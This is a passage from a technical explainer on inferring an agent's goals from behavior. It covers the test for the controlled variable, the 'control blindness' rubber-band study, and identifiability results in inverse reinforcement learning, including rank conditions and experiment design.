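These correlations measure how well the models predict people's guesses, which might all be wrong. The researchers drew the paths themselves, and in the first two experiments they also gave participants a list of possible goals. Inferring the real aim of a real person without a list is harder.

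### Testing what an agent keeps constant

William Powers proposed a way to check such guesses, called the test for the controlled variable. It comes from perceptual control theory, which grew out of control engineering and treats intentional behavior as acting to keep some perceived quantity at a chosen level. The controlled variable is the quantity that the agent protects from outside influences in this way. For someone in a shower, it might be the temperature of the water. The test has four steps:

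1. Guess what the agent keeps constant. The bather keeps adjusting the hot tap, so the observer guesses that it is the temperature.
2. Disturb that quantity, and work out what would happen if the agent did nothing. The observer runs enough hot water elsewhere in the house to cool the shower by 5 degrees if nobody touches the tap.
3. Measure how much of the disturbance the agent cancels.
4. If the disturbance has its full effect, revise the guess and test again. The bather may have been adjusting the tap to keep up the water pressure.

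The measurement in the third step is

$$\text{share cancelled} = 1 - \frac{\text{observed change}}{\text{change expected if the agent did nothing}}$$

If the shower cools by only half a degree, the bather has cancelled 1 − 0.5/5, or 90%, of the disturbance.

A person who keeps a quantity constant despite a disturbance may not be aiming at that quantity, because several quantities can stay constant together. A bather who keeps the water at the same temperature also keeps the amount of steam in the room roughly the same. The observer could open a window, which clears the steam and leaves the water as warm as before. If the bather doesn't react, the steam was a side effect. A failure to keep the temperature constant can also mislead, since the bather may care about the temperature but have run out of hot water. The observer also has to check that the bather is the one cancelling the disturbance,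 because an automatic valve would produce the same temperature readings.

The controlled variable is easy to overlook because it barely changes. According to The Psychologist, a magazine, the theory predicts no reliable statistical relationship between an input that an agent holds steady and the agent's actions. A researcher who looks for things that vary with the behavior may therefore miss the variable that the behavior is meant to control.

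*Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) showed how badly observers can do at judging the aim of an action. It used a demonstration devised by Powers, in which two people each hold a pen in one loop of a rubber band with a knot in the middle. The demonstrator moves one pen around on a whiteboard, and the volunteer is told to keep the knot over a dot. The volunteer therefore has to move the opposite way each time the demonstrator moves, and both pens leave a tangle of lines on the board.

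Willett and colleagues showed people a 32-second video of this and asked what the volunteer's instructions had been. None of the roughly 100 university visitors in the first study answered correctly. Many thought the volunteer was drawing something, such as a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing. In an online study, 26 of the 203 people who hadn't seen the demonstration before (13%) answered correctly. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the errors. In a third study, 5 of 40 people told to watch the knot answered correctly, as did 4 of 39 told to watch the pen.

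Willett and colleagues then built a computer model of a volunteer whose only goal is to keep the knot in place. Let v be the position of the volunteer's pen, d the position of the demonstrator's pen and k the position of the knot, all in one dimension. The model assumes that k = v + d, so moving either pen moves the knot. At each moment, the model updates the volunteer's pen by the rule

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \text{slow} \times \bigl[\text{gain} \times (\text{ref} - k) - v\bigr]$$

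Here, ref is where the volunteer wants the knot, gain is how strongly the volunteer reacts to an error, and slow sets how quickly the pen responds. If ref is 0 and the demonstrator's pen stops at d, the volunteer's pen settles where v = −gain × k. Putting this into k = v + d gives k = d / (1 + gain). With a gain of 9, the knot settles at d / 10 rather than at d, where it would be if the volunteer did nothing, so the volunteer has cancelled 90% of the disturbance.

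When given the demonstrator's movements from the video, this model reproduced the volunteer's movements with a correlation of 0.98. It drew nearly the same kangaroos, although it had no goal of drawing.

Willett and colleagues first assumed that the volunteer was keeping the knot exactly over the dot, which gave a typical error of 7% of the possible range. The error fell to about 3% when they allowed the model's target to be slightly to one side of the dot. They explain the offset by the volunteer's viewing angle, which would have made the knot look as if it were over the dot when it was slightly off.

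Even so, the close fit doesn't rule out a popular wrong answer among viewers, that the volunteer was trying to do the opposite of what the demonstrator did. Keeping the knot at 0 requires v = −d, so a volunteer who was deliberately mirroring the other pen would have made almost the same movements. Willett and colleagues reply that their model responds only to the knot and has no information about the demonstrator's pen, so mirroring can be a side effect. Here, we know the volunteer's aim from the instructions. When an agent's instructions are unknown, the observer needs a disturbance that makes the two aims require different movements, such as a band with one half stiffer than the other. To hold the knot still, the volunteer would then have to move a different distance than the demonstrator, while a volunteer who was mirroring would let the knot drift.

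### When the end of the route is itself a means

Obstacles and disturbances can show where an agent is trying to go, but not why it wants to be there. Participants in the third maze experiment could tell that the alien meant to pass through a certain square, but not whether it liked the square or had something to collect there. Someone who stops at the market on the way home, wherever they start from, evidently means to go there, but they might no longer go if a shop delivered the same groceries to their door.

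Willett and colleagues place the volunteer's aim in a hierarchy of this kind. The volunteer pulls on the rubber band to keep the knot over the dot, and keeps the knot over the dot to follow the instructions. Disturbing the knot shows only that the volunteer wants it over the dot. To test whether that is a means, the demonstrator could ask the volunteer to hold the knot over a corner of the board instead. A volunteer who promptly moves it there was not attached to the dot. Following the instructions may also be a means, which the demonstrator could test by leaving the room to see whether the volunteer carries on.

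More obstacles would not show whether Romeo loves Juliet or wants her family's money, because he would climb the walls to reach her in either case. To find out, the observer has to leave Juliet where she is and remove what Romeo might gain by reaching her, as with the useless key in the hall. For example, Juliet's father could disinherit her and make sure that Romeo hears of it.

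## How much must environments differ before the goal can be recovered?

Disinheriting Juliet can settle a choice between two hypotheses about Romeo. An observer without such a short list has to consider every possible reward, and many may still fit the agent's behavior after one well-chosen change. The basic results on how much variation is enough assume that the observer knows the transition dynamics and the agent's whole policy, including what it does in states it rarely visits. Even then, the observer can't recover the reward from one environment without further assumptions about the reward. Two environments are often enough if they differ in the right way.

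### Why one environment is not enough

An agent that always takes the best action reveals which action is best, but not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore study an agent that chooses slightly at random. It maximizes its reward plus a bonus for varied behavior, equal to λ times the entropy of its policy. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. Such an agent picks action a in state s with probability

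$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda}$$

Here, Q is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of what follows, and V is the value of the state, with the bonuses included. Reddy and colleagues used the same rule with λ = 1. When λ is close to 0, the agent nearly always takes the best action, and when λ is large, it chooses almost at random.

The randomness helps the observer, because it turns frequencies into sizes. If λ = 1 and the agent picks one action three times as often as another, the Q of the first is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. But Q combines what the agent gets now with what it expects later, and that is the combination the observer wants to take apart. Cao and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact extent of the problem. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and has v as its value:

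$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

On the right, the observer knows the policy π, the transition probabilities P, the discount factor γ, and λ. The sum is the average of v over the possible next states. Only v is unknown, and the observer can assign it any values.

The formula follows from the choice rule. Rearranging the rule gives Q = V + λ log π, and the reward is Q minus the discounted value of the next state. Behavior determines π but not V.

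Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state. In a world with 18 states and 5 actions, the policy supplies 72 independent numbers for 90 rewards, which leaves 18 unknowns.

In a small example, a swing door connects a hall and a library. In either room, the agent can wait or push through the door. Suppose γ = 0.9, λ = 1, and the agent chooses each action half the time in both rooms. It might be indifferent to everything or have the mixed preferences in the second row.

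| Agent | Waiting in the hall | Pushing the door from the hall | Waiting in the library | Pushing the door from the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflicted | 0 | −9 | 1 | 10 |

The conflicted agent hates pushing the door on its way in and loves pushing it on its way out. It also values being in the library 10 more than being in the hall. That advantage comes one step after the agent enters, so it counts as 9 and exactly cancels the unpleasantness of going in. The two agents therefore behave identically, and a longer recording would not tell them apart. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* credits this limit to Cao and colleagues and to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002), and says it holds "regardless of how rich the data is." *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite worlds to much more general ones,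 including those with continuous states and actions.

An observer can avoid the limit by making assumptions about the reward. Assuming that the reward depends only on where the agent is rules out the conflicted agent, which gets 1 for waiting in the library and 10 for leaving it. Cao and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a single environment can be enough if its actions lead to sufficiently varied states. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the candidates with other assumptions, such as that the reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere.

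These assumptions are risky when trying to tell final goals from instrumental steps. A reward that depends only on the state cannot represent the effort an action takes, and in the earlier example the effort of fetching the key hid the agent's fondness for it. An observer who assumes a sparse reward has partly decided in advance that the agent has few final goals.

### What a second environment adds

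Suppose the door jams, so that a push moves the agent only half the time. The indifferent agent still pushes half the time. The conflicted agent pushes 31% of the time when it is in the hall and 69% of the time when it is in the library. It gets −9 for every push from the hall, including failed ones, so the library's advantage no longer makes up for the −9.

In general, each environment yields its own version of the formula, with its own unknown values v₁ and v₂ but the same reward on the left. Setting the two versions equal gives one equation for every combination of state and action:

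$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_2(a \mid s)} = \Bigl[v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} P_2(s' \mid s,a)\,v_2(s')\Bigr] - \Bigl[v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} P_1(s' \mid s,a)\,v_1(s')\Bigr]$$

The observer knows the left side, so there are nk equations for 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the right side can be zero everywhere only when the values are constant across states. For such a pair, either no single reward fits both policies, or the observer can recover the reward up to a constant. If no single reward fits, either the agent's wants changed between the environments or the agent doesn't choose in the way the model assumes.

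Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this definition into a test that a computer can run. Let |S| be the number of states and I the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix P with subscript a holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

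$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

The superscripts 1 and 2 mark the environments. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a linear combination of the others. This matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each unknown value. Its highest possible rank is 2|S| − 1, because a constant added to every reward can never be determined.

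With two rooms, the required rank is 3. For the normal door and the jammed door, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 \\ 1 & -0.9 & 0.55 & -0.45 \\ -0.9 & 1 & -0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows stand for waiting in the hall, waiting in the library, pushing from the hall and pushing from the library. The first two columns have the same sum as the last two, which accounts for the unavoidable constant. The columns have no other linear relation, so the rank is 3 and the pair passes. The observer can recover the conflicted agent's −9, 0, 1 and 10 from the percentages, up to a constant.

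If the second environment is the same as the first, the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 \\ 1 & -0.9 & 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 & -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last two columns repeat the first two, so the rank is 2 and the test fails.

Two environments can also differ greatly and still not let us recover the goal. Suppose a guard moves the agent around, so that whatever it does, it ends up in the library with probability 0.25 in one environment and 0.75 in the other. The rows for waiting are then the same as the rows for pushing, which leaves only two distinct rows, so the rank is again at most 2. Since the agent's choices don't affect where it ends up, we can't infer from them how much it cares about where it ends up.

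### How many changes the key and the door would need

Unlocking the door in the locked-door world does not satisfy the rank condition. Suppose the world has three states (the hall without the key, the hall with the key, and the second room) and the agent can wait in any of them. The required rank is then 5. Unlocking the door changes the result of only one move, because pushing the door without the key now leads to the second room. The rank is only 4, so one number besides the constant stays free.

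That number concerns the key. Suppose an agent gets a reward of −9 for reaching for the key, 1 for each step it carries the key and 10 for pushing the door with the key in its hand. With γ = 0.9, these rewards cancel in the same way as the conflicted agent's did, so the agent behaves exactly like one without them, whether the door is locked or open. The observer could tell the two agents apart by also making the key slippery, so that a grab succeeds only half the time. The agent would then get the −9 on every attempt but the other rewards only after a successful one. With both changes, the rank rises to 5.

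The same reasoning gives a minimum for larger worlds. If the agent can always wait in place and the discount factor doesn't change, each move whose result differs between the two environments can remove at most one free number. To recover the whole reward in a world of n states, the second environment therefore has to alter the results of at least n − 1 moves. Opening one door at a time would take many doors, whereas a slippery floor alters nearly every move at once.

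For the disappearance argument, though, unlocking the door may be enough. An agent whose positive and negative rewards for the key cancel out gains nothing overall by taking it, and its behavior with the door open shows this. The observer doesn't learn how those rewards are divided among reaching for the key, carrying it and using it. But recovering the whole reward is more ambitious than finding out whether the key is worth a detour for its own sake.

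When two environments are not enough to recover the goal, adding more can help. For three environments, Rolland and colleagues give a larger matrix, which must have rank 3|S| − 1 for the goal to be recoverable.

### Changing only the agent's patience

The observer can also keep the dynamics fixed and compare behavior under two discount factors. An instrumental step appeals to the agent because of what follows, so it becomes less appealing as the agent becomes less patient, while an immediate reward does not. With the normal swing door and a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the indifferent agent still pushes half the time. The conflicted agent pushes about 2% of the time from the hall and 98% from the library, because the later benefits of the library no longer make up for going in.

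Rolland and colleagues show that two different discount factors are enough if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} P_{a_1} - P_{a_2} \\ \vdots \\ P_{a_1} - P_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = |S| - 1$$

This requires the available actions to lead to sufficiently different places. In the two rooms, the required rank is 1, and waiting and pushing differ enough to reach it.

Cao and colleagues tested the idea on a randomly generated world with 10 states and 5 actions. They first gave a program the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.95 and had it search from six random starting points for a reward that matched. The program reproduced the behavior almost perfectly each time, but the rewards it found were wrong. When they added the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the program consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

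It's hard to make a person more or less patient, and comparing a patient person with an impatient one works only if they want the same things. But an experimenter can imitate impatience by announcing that the game may end after any round. If the person believes that the game continues with probability 0.5 after each round, a discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as one of 0.45.

### Tests of the rank condition

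Rolland and colleagues ran their test on randomly generated transition dynamics with 18 states and 5 actions. The test requires a rank of 2 × 18 − 1 = 35, and all 100 random cases reached it. This is expected because randomly drawn probabilities almost never line up in the way that makes the test fail. The locked-door example shows that environments that differ in only a few places can easily fail the test.

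Their second test is closer to a real change of environment. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 100 squares. With probability 1 − α it goes where it intended, and otherwise it lands on a random neighboring square. The reward depends on both the square and the move, with a penalty of 30 for going right, 20 for going down, 10 for going left and none for going up. The researchers compared noise levels of α = 0.4 and α = 0.2, keeping the discount factor at 0.9. The pair passed the rank test, and the program recovered the reward up to a constant. It also succeeded when they fixed the noise and varied the discount factor.

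In both tests, the program had the exact policies of agents that followed the assumed choice rule. The results confirm that the algebra works and that a general change in noise can provide enough variation. They don't show that anyone could recover a person's goal from a few recordings.

### When the observer's knowledge is approximate

A rank is a yes-or-no matter, and a tiny error in the estimated dynamics can change the answer. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. It uses the singular values of the matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix responds to different combinations of the unknown values. The smallest is always 0 because of the constant. Let σ be the second smallest, calculated from the estimated dynamics, let ε be the largest error in any of the estimated transition matrices, and let |A| be the number of actions. The true environments are sure to pass the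 test if

$$\sigma > \varepsilon \sqrt{2|A|}\,\max(\gamma_1, \gamma_2)$$

For the normal and the jammed door, σ is about 0.042 and the right side is 1.8ε, so ε has to be below 0.023. If the observer misjudges how often the jammed door opens by the same amount from both rooms, the error counts double, so the guarantee holds for errors up to about 1.2 percentage points. If the jammed door opened 99% of the time instead of 50%, the pair would still pass the rank test, but this limit would shrink to about 0.02 percentage points. Halving the error in the estimates takes about four times as many observations, so a larger change of environment can greatly reduce the number of observations needed.

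The observer also has to estimate the policy, usually from a limited number of demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how poor the results can be even when the rank condition holds, using an example that resembles the two rooms with the guard. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in a good state and 0 in a bad one. In the first environment, it lands in the bad state with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, the probability of landing there is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it by a small amount β.

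Any β above 0 passes the rank test. But when β is small, the agent has almost no reason to prefer one action to another, so its choices are nearly random in both environments. The reversed reward, under which the agent prefers the bad state, fits those choices almost as well as the true reward does. In a new environment where choices matter more, an agent trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.81 in total discounted value.

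Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different the environments are. In any environment, some changes to the reward make no difference to behavior. The measure is the angle between the sets of such changes in two environments. If the sets point in clearly different directions, the recovered reward will work well in any environment. If they are nearly parallel, small errors in the estimated behavior can lead to large errors in the recovered reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned in a single environment can remain useful after small changes to the dynamics.

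Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much varying the environment helps when demonstrations are scarce. Their program saw 100 demonstrations in randomly generated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, then used the reward it had inferred to act in 1,000 new environments. When the ten training environments were all about equally different from one another, a program that saw all its demonstrations in one of them fell short of the best possible result by 0.182 in its worst new environment, while one that took the ten in turn fell short by 0.032. When some of the ten were much more alike than others, the difference was smaller: the program trained in one environment fell short by 0.244, and the one that took them in turn by 0.196.

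They also prove that the error in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveals, and more demonstrations in those environments will not reduce it.

### Predicting behavior in a third environment

An observer who only wants to predict what the agent will do when the door is open and the floor is wet needs only the parts of the reward that matter there. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing the agent in two environments is enough to predict its behavior in a third exactly when watching it in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. This condition holds when the rank of the matrix for all three environments is exactly |S| higher than the rank of the matrix for the first two. Every reward that fits the first two environments then leads to the same policy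 in the third, even if the observer can't tell which reward is the true one.

They tested this on a version of the grid where wind pushes the agent one extra square in a random direction. The agent can't influence the wind, so the wind is an exogenous variable, and the reward can't be identified from any number of environments that differ only in their wind. But after the program had data from four different wind patterns, further patterns added no information, and it could predict the agent's policy under winds that weren't in the data.

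Behavior under two discount factors is not always enough to predict behavior under a third. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions in which the prediction fails, because behavior under the third discount factor would reveal something new about the reward. They also prove that the prediction works if one action can be taken either before or after any other action without changing the probabilities of where the agent ends up. Waiting in place is such an action, so the prediction always works in a world where the agent can stay where it is.

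Learning in one environment may prepare an observer for a second, but not vice versa. In an example from *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), teaching a program in the first environment produces a reward that works in both, while teaching it only in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the observer is also a player, and its behavior changes the environment of the agent it is learning about. The aim there is also weaker than recovering the exact reward.

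### What no change of dynamics removes

The constant remains unknown, so the observer can learn that the agent likes the library more than the hall, but not whether it enjoys both or just finds the library less unpleasant.

The other remaining ambiguity appears if the reward may depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. The conflicted agent hated *pushing* the door from the hall, whether or not it got through. A third agent might hate *entering the library*, so that it gets the −9 only when the door opens. It gets 10 when it leaves the library and 1 when it is still there after a step. With the normal door, nobody could tell these two agents apart. With the jammed door, the conflicted agent changes its behavior, but the third agent keeps pushing half the time, just like the indifferent one.

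This is a case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Cao and colleagues explain that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any transition dynamics. The third agent's feelings come from setting Φ to 0 for the hall and −10 for the library. Later papers often also use "shaping" for the freedom left by a single environment. In that case, the extra reward depends on the *average* result of an action under one set of dynamics, so a second set can expose it. When the extra reward depends on what actually happens, it adjusts automatically to any new dynamics.

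Shaping has no effect because the extra amounts cancel whatever happens. Suppose the third agent enters the library, waits there for one step and leaves. With γ = 0.9, the extra amounts are −9, then 0.9 × 1, then 0.81 × 10, which add up to 0. If it stays in the library forever, it gets −9 and then 1 at every later step. Those later amounts are worth 9 after discounting, so the total is again 0. In general, the sum depends only on the agent's starting state.

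Whether this remainder matters depends on what the observer wants to know. It doesn't affect predictions of behavior as long as the discount factor stays the same. It also barely blurs the distinction between means and ends if, as in Yudkowsky's account, agents want complete outcomes. On that account, the third agent doesn't care whether it visits the library, and it would never give anything up to enter or avoid it. Shaping therefore can't hide a final goal that the agent would ever make a sacrifice for.

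The cancellation can hide how the agent feels along the way. An agent that dreads going in and is relieved to get out differs from one that feels nothing, and that difference might matter to someone concerned with the agent's well-being. The cancellation also works for only one discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.5, the third agent behaves like the conflicted one and almost always leaves the library when it can, so an observer who varied the discount factor would detect the difference.

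### Agents that choose imperfectly

All of this assumes that the agent follows the rule of slightly random choice, and Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not. If the observer has the wrong λ but the agent's true λ is the same in both environments, the recovered rewards are all too large or too small by the same factor, so their relative sizes are still right. Rolland and colleagues also show that their results hold for a wider family of rules that replace entropy with other measures of variety. The error is worse if the agent is more careful in one environment than in the other, because the observer will then mistake a change in attention for evidence about reward.

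The equations can help the observer detect such mistakes. With 18 states and 5 actions there are 90 equations, and only 35 are needed to find the values. An agent that makes unsystematic errors will usually violate some of the other 55, so the observer at least knows that something is wrong. A mistake that the agent repeats in every environment is more dangerous, because a steady habit can look much like a reward for the habitual action.

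The guarantees weaken only slightly when an agent falls slightly short of the assumed behavior. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that their guarantees still hold with an additional error term. Villin and colleagues prove the same for their method, where the additional error is proportional to how far the agent's behavior falls short of the best. The guarantees therefore remain useful for small lapses, but they offer little for people who make large and regular errors.

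Imperfect agents can even be useful. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine the behavior of several agents that share a goal but pursue it with different degrees of skill. For each agent, the observer sets a limit on how far its behavior might fall short of the best possible. The method discards any reward under which an agent would exceed its limit. Adding an agent can shrink the set of remaining rewards but never enlarge it. If the agents' behavior is varied enough, the policy that is best for the shared goal is also best under every remaining reward, even when none of the agents comes close to that policy.

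This depends on the stated limits being correct. If the observer overestimates an agent's skill, the method may reject the true reward. The limit may also be hard to set for a real person, because judging how far someone falls short requires some idea of their goal. Kim and colleagues also keep the environment fixed, so their method cannot replace varying it. If the door were always locked, watching many clumsy treasure hunters would reveal no more about the key than watching one perfect treasure hunter.

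An agent may also choose well but misunderstand its environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats both the agent's beliefs about the world and its goals as unknown. It examines which actions the agent might take in a changed environment, given all the beliefs and goals the observer can't rule out, rather than looking for a single reward.

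## How should an experimenter choose which environments to try?

An observer can use the rank condition to check whether two given environments differ enough, but not to choose which environments to set up. Each one takes time to try, and the agent may not tolerate many. Amin and Singh studied the choice for an experimenter who can rearrange the world freely and for one who can only move the walls of a maze.

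Amin and Singh first separate two kinds of uncertainty about a reward function. *Representational unidentifiability* covers differences that never affect any choice, such as doubling every reward. They set these differences aside by rescaling each reward function to run from 0 to 1, so that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. *Experimental unidentifiability* remains because the observer hasn't yet tried an environment in which the candidate reward functions lead to different behavior.

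No series of experiments can rule out that the agent is indifferent to all outcomes, because any behavior is consistent with indifference. Amin and Singh therefore require the experimenter to recover the reward only if the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

In their grid, an agent heading for square x may or may not also want square y, which is a case of experimental unidentifiability. A second layout of walls reveals that the agent does want y. A third shows how much, because the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent stays where it ends up, collecting the reward at every step, then preferring y at 4 steps to x at 11 means it values y at least 0.9⁷ (about 48%) as much as x.

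### When the experimenter can set any dynamics

Amin and Singh's first method is for an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. Suppose the world has eight rooms, and the experimenter wants to know each room's reward to within 1/16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The experimenter begins by finding the best and the worst room. In the first environment, the rooms form four pairs. In each room, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the paired room. An agent that stays in the kitchen when it could move to the library likes the kitchen at least as much as the library. Keeping one room from each pair leaves four candidates for the best room. A second environment reduces them to two, and a third to one. The experimenter then finds the worst room in the same way, using three more environments.

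The experimenter then makes the best and worst rooms impossible to leave. In each of the other six rooms, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the best room with probability p and to the worst room otherwise. Since the best room has reward 1 and the worst has reward 0, the gamble is worth p per step. If the agent stays, the room's reward is at least p, and if it gambles, the reward is at most p. For a room with a true reward of 0.7, the search goes like this:

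| Environment | Chance of the best room | What the agent does | Possible range of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/2 | stays | 0.5 to 1 |
| 8 | 3/4 | gambles | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 9 | 5/8 | stays | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 10 | 11/16 | stays | 0.6875 to 0.75 |

Each environment halves the range, so four of them shrink it to 1/16. The six rooms can have different gambles, which lets the experimenter search them all at once. The total is 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 environments. (Seven would do if the experimenter looked for the best and the worst room at the same time, pairing winners with winners and losers with losers.)

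With d states and a precision of ε, the method takes about 2 log₂ d + log₂(1/ε) environments, which Amin and Singh write as O(log(d/ε)). For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, that is 27. The agent here always takes the better option, so each choice shows only which of two options it prefers. Two environments could be enough for the slightly random agent of the previous section, because the frequencies of its choices show how strongly it prefers one action to another.

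The method separates final goals from instrumental steps because a room where the agent stays forever can't be a means to anything else. An agent that wanted the key only to open the door would not prefer staying in the hall with the key to staying there without it. This is close to Moore's test of isolation, except that the agent has to live in the isolated world instead of imagining it. The agent's patience doesn't affect the comparison, because the rewards from staying and from gambling begin at the same time.

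### Changing the pay instead of the world

An experimenter who can't change people's surroundings may still be able to offer them rewards. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) assumes that a person has a fixed intrinsic reward θ, that each task adds a known reward R, and that the person acts to maximize θ + R. For a driver, R might be a reward for parking the car, while θ includes courtesy to other drivers, whatever the task.

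In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state where the total reward is 0. If the person stays in state s, then θ(s) + R(s) is at least 0. The experimenter then lowers R(s), or raises it if the person left, and repeats the task. If each θ(s) lies between −1 and 1, five tasks narrow it down to a range of 1/16. Estimating θ to within ε takes O(log(1/ε)) tasks, regardless of the number of states, because the reference state replaces the search for the best and worst states. In the hall, the experimenter would adjust a fine for taking the useless key until the agent leaves it on the table.

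Amin and colleagues also consider a program that has to take whatever tasks come along. It acts on the person's behalf, and whenever its policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person demonstrates what they would have done. The program keeps track of the rewards that are still possible by enclosing them in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and acts as if the reward at the center were the true one. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the program encloses the remaining half in a new, smaller one. The number of mistakes can never exceed

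$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

Here d is the number of states other than the reference state. With eight states and ε = 1/16, the limit is 574 mistakes. This is a worst-case limit, but Amin and colleagues prove that if the tasks are chosen to be as unhelpful as possible, every method makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

The guarantee covers the program's mistakes, not whether it learns what the person wants. If the same task came up every day, the program could copy the person after one demonstration and never make another mistake, without learning which parts of the routine were means and which were ends.

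### When only some environments are available

Most experimenters can't make a step from the bottom of a maze lead to the top. Amin and Singh's second method chooses from a list of feasible environments. It keeps the set of all rewards that fit the behavior so far. If the agent follows policy π in some environment and always chooses as well as it can, its reward must satisfy, for every action a,

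$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

R is the list of rewards, P_π holds the transition probabilities under the agent's policy, and P_a holds those for taking action a everywhere. The condition means the agent could never do better by taking action a once and then going back to its policy. Geometrically, the rewards that meet all these conditions form a solid with flat faces, and each new environment can cut off part of it.

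For each environment on the list, the method calculates how much volume the observation would remove if the agent behaved in the least informative way that the remaining rewards allow. It then picks the environment where this worst-case reduction is largest. Such a method is called greedy because it considers only the next step.

Greedy choices are nearly as good as the best possible plan here, though they can be poor in general, because an observation never removes more volume late in the series than it would have removed earlier. If the best plan can guarantee to remove a certain share of the original solid's volume with n environments, the greedy method comes within ε of that share after at most n ln(1/ε) environments. For example, if the best plan uses 5 environments, the greedy method gets within 1 percentage point of its share after about 23.

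Amin and Singh tried this on mazes of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had 1, and the rest had 0. The experimenter could build walls and, in the main test, saw what the agent would do from every square. Computing the exact volumes was impractical, so the program compared 10 sampled mazes in each round, using 1,000 sampled rewards. The error is the largest mistake about any one square, averaged over 20 simulations.

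| Method | Mazes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | above 5 |
| Better of two ways of drawing mazes at random | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 25 | 0.27 |

Five of the agent's six final goals have a reward of only 1, so an error of 0.97 is large enough to make one of them look like a square the agent doesn't care about, while an error of 0.27 is not. Random mazes also seemed to stop helping after a while, perhaps because they repeated what earlier mazes had already shown.

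### Looking for the most costly mistake

The greedy method treats every part of the remaining volume alike, even if part of it concerns a square that the agent would never visit in any available maze. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment where the current estimate would do worst. They look for the environment T that solves

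$$\max_{T}\,\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[V^{*}_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\bigr]$$

V* is the reward the best policy would earn in T if R were the true reward function, and the term with π is what policy π would earn. The difference is the regret, or the loss from not knowing R. The expectation averages this regret over the reward functions that are still plausible, weighted by their probability. Minimizing over π gives the best compromise policy, the one with the lowest average regret, and maximizing over T gives the environment where that policy's average regret is highest.

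For example, suppose the observer thinks the key on the table is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 in itself.

| Door | Effort of fetching the key | If its own worth is 0 | If its own worth is 1 | Expected regret of the best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 3 | fetches it | fetches it | 0 |
| Open | 3 | leaves it | leaves it | 0 |
| Open | 0.9 | leaves it | fetches it | 0.05 |
| Open | 0.5 | leaves it | fetches it | 0.25 |

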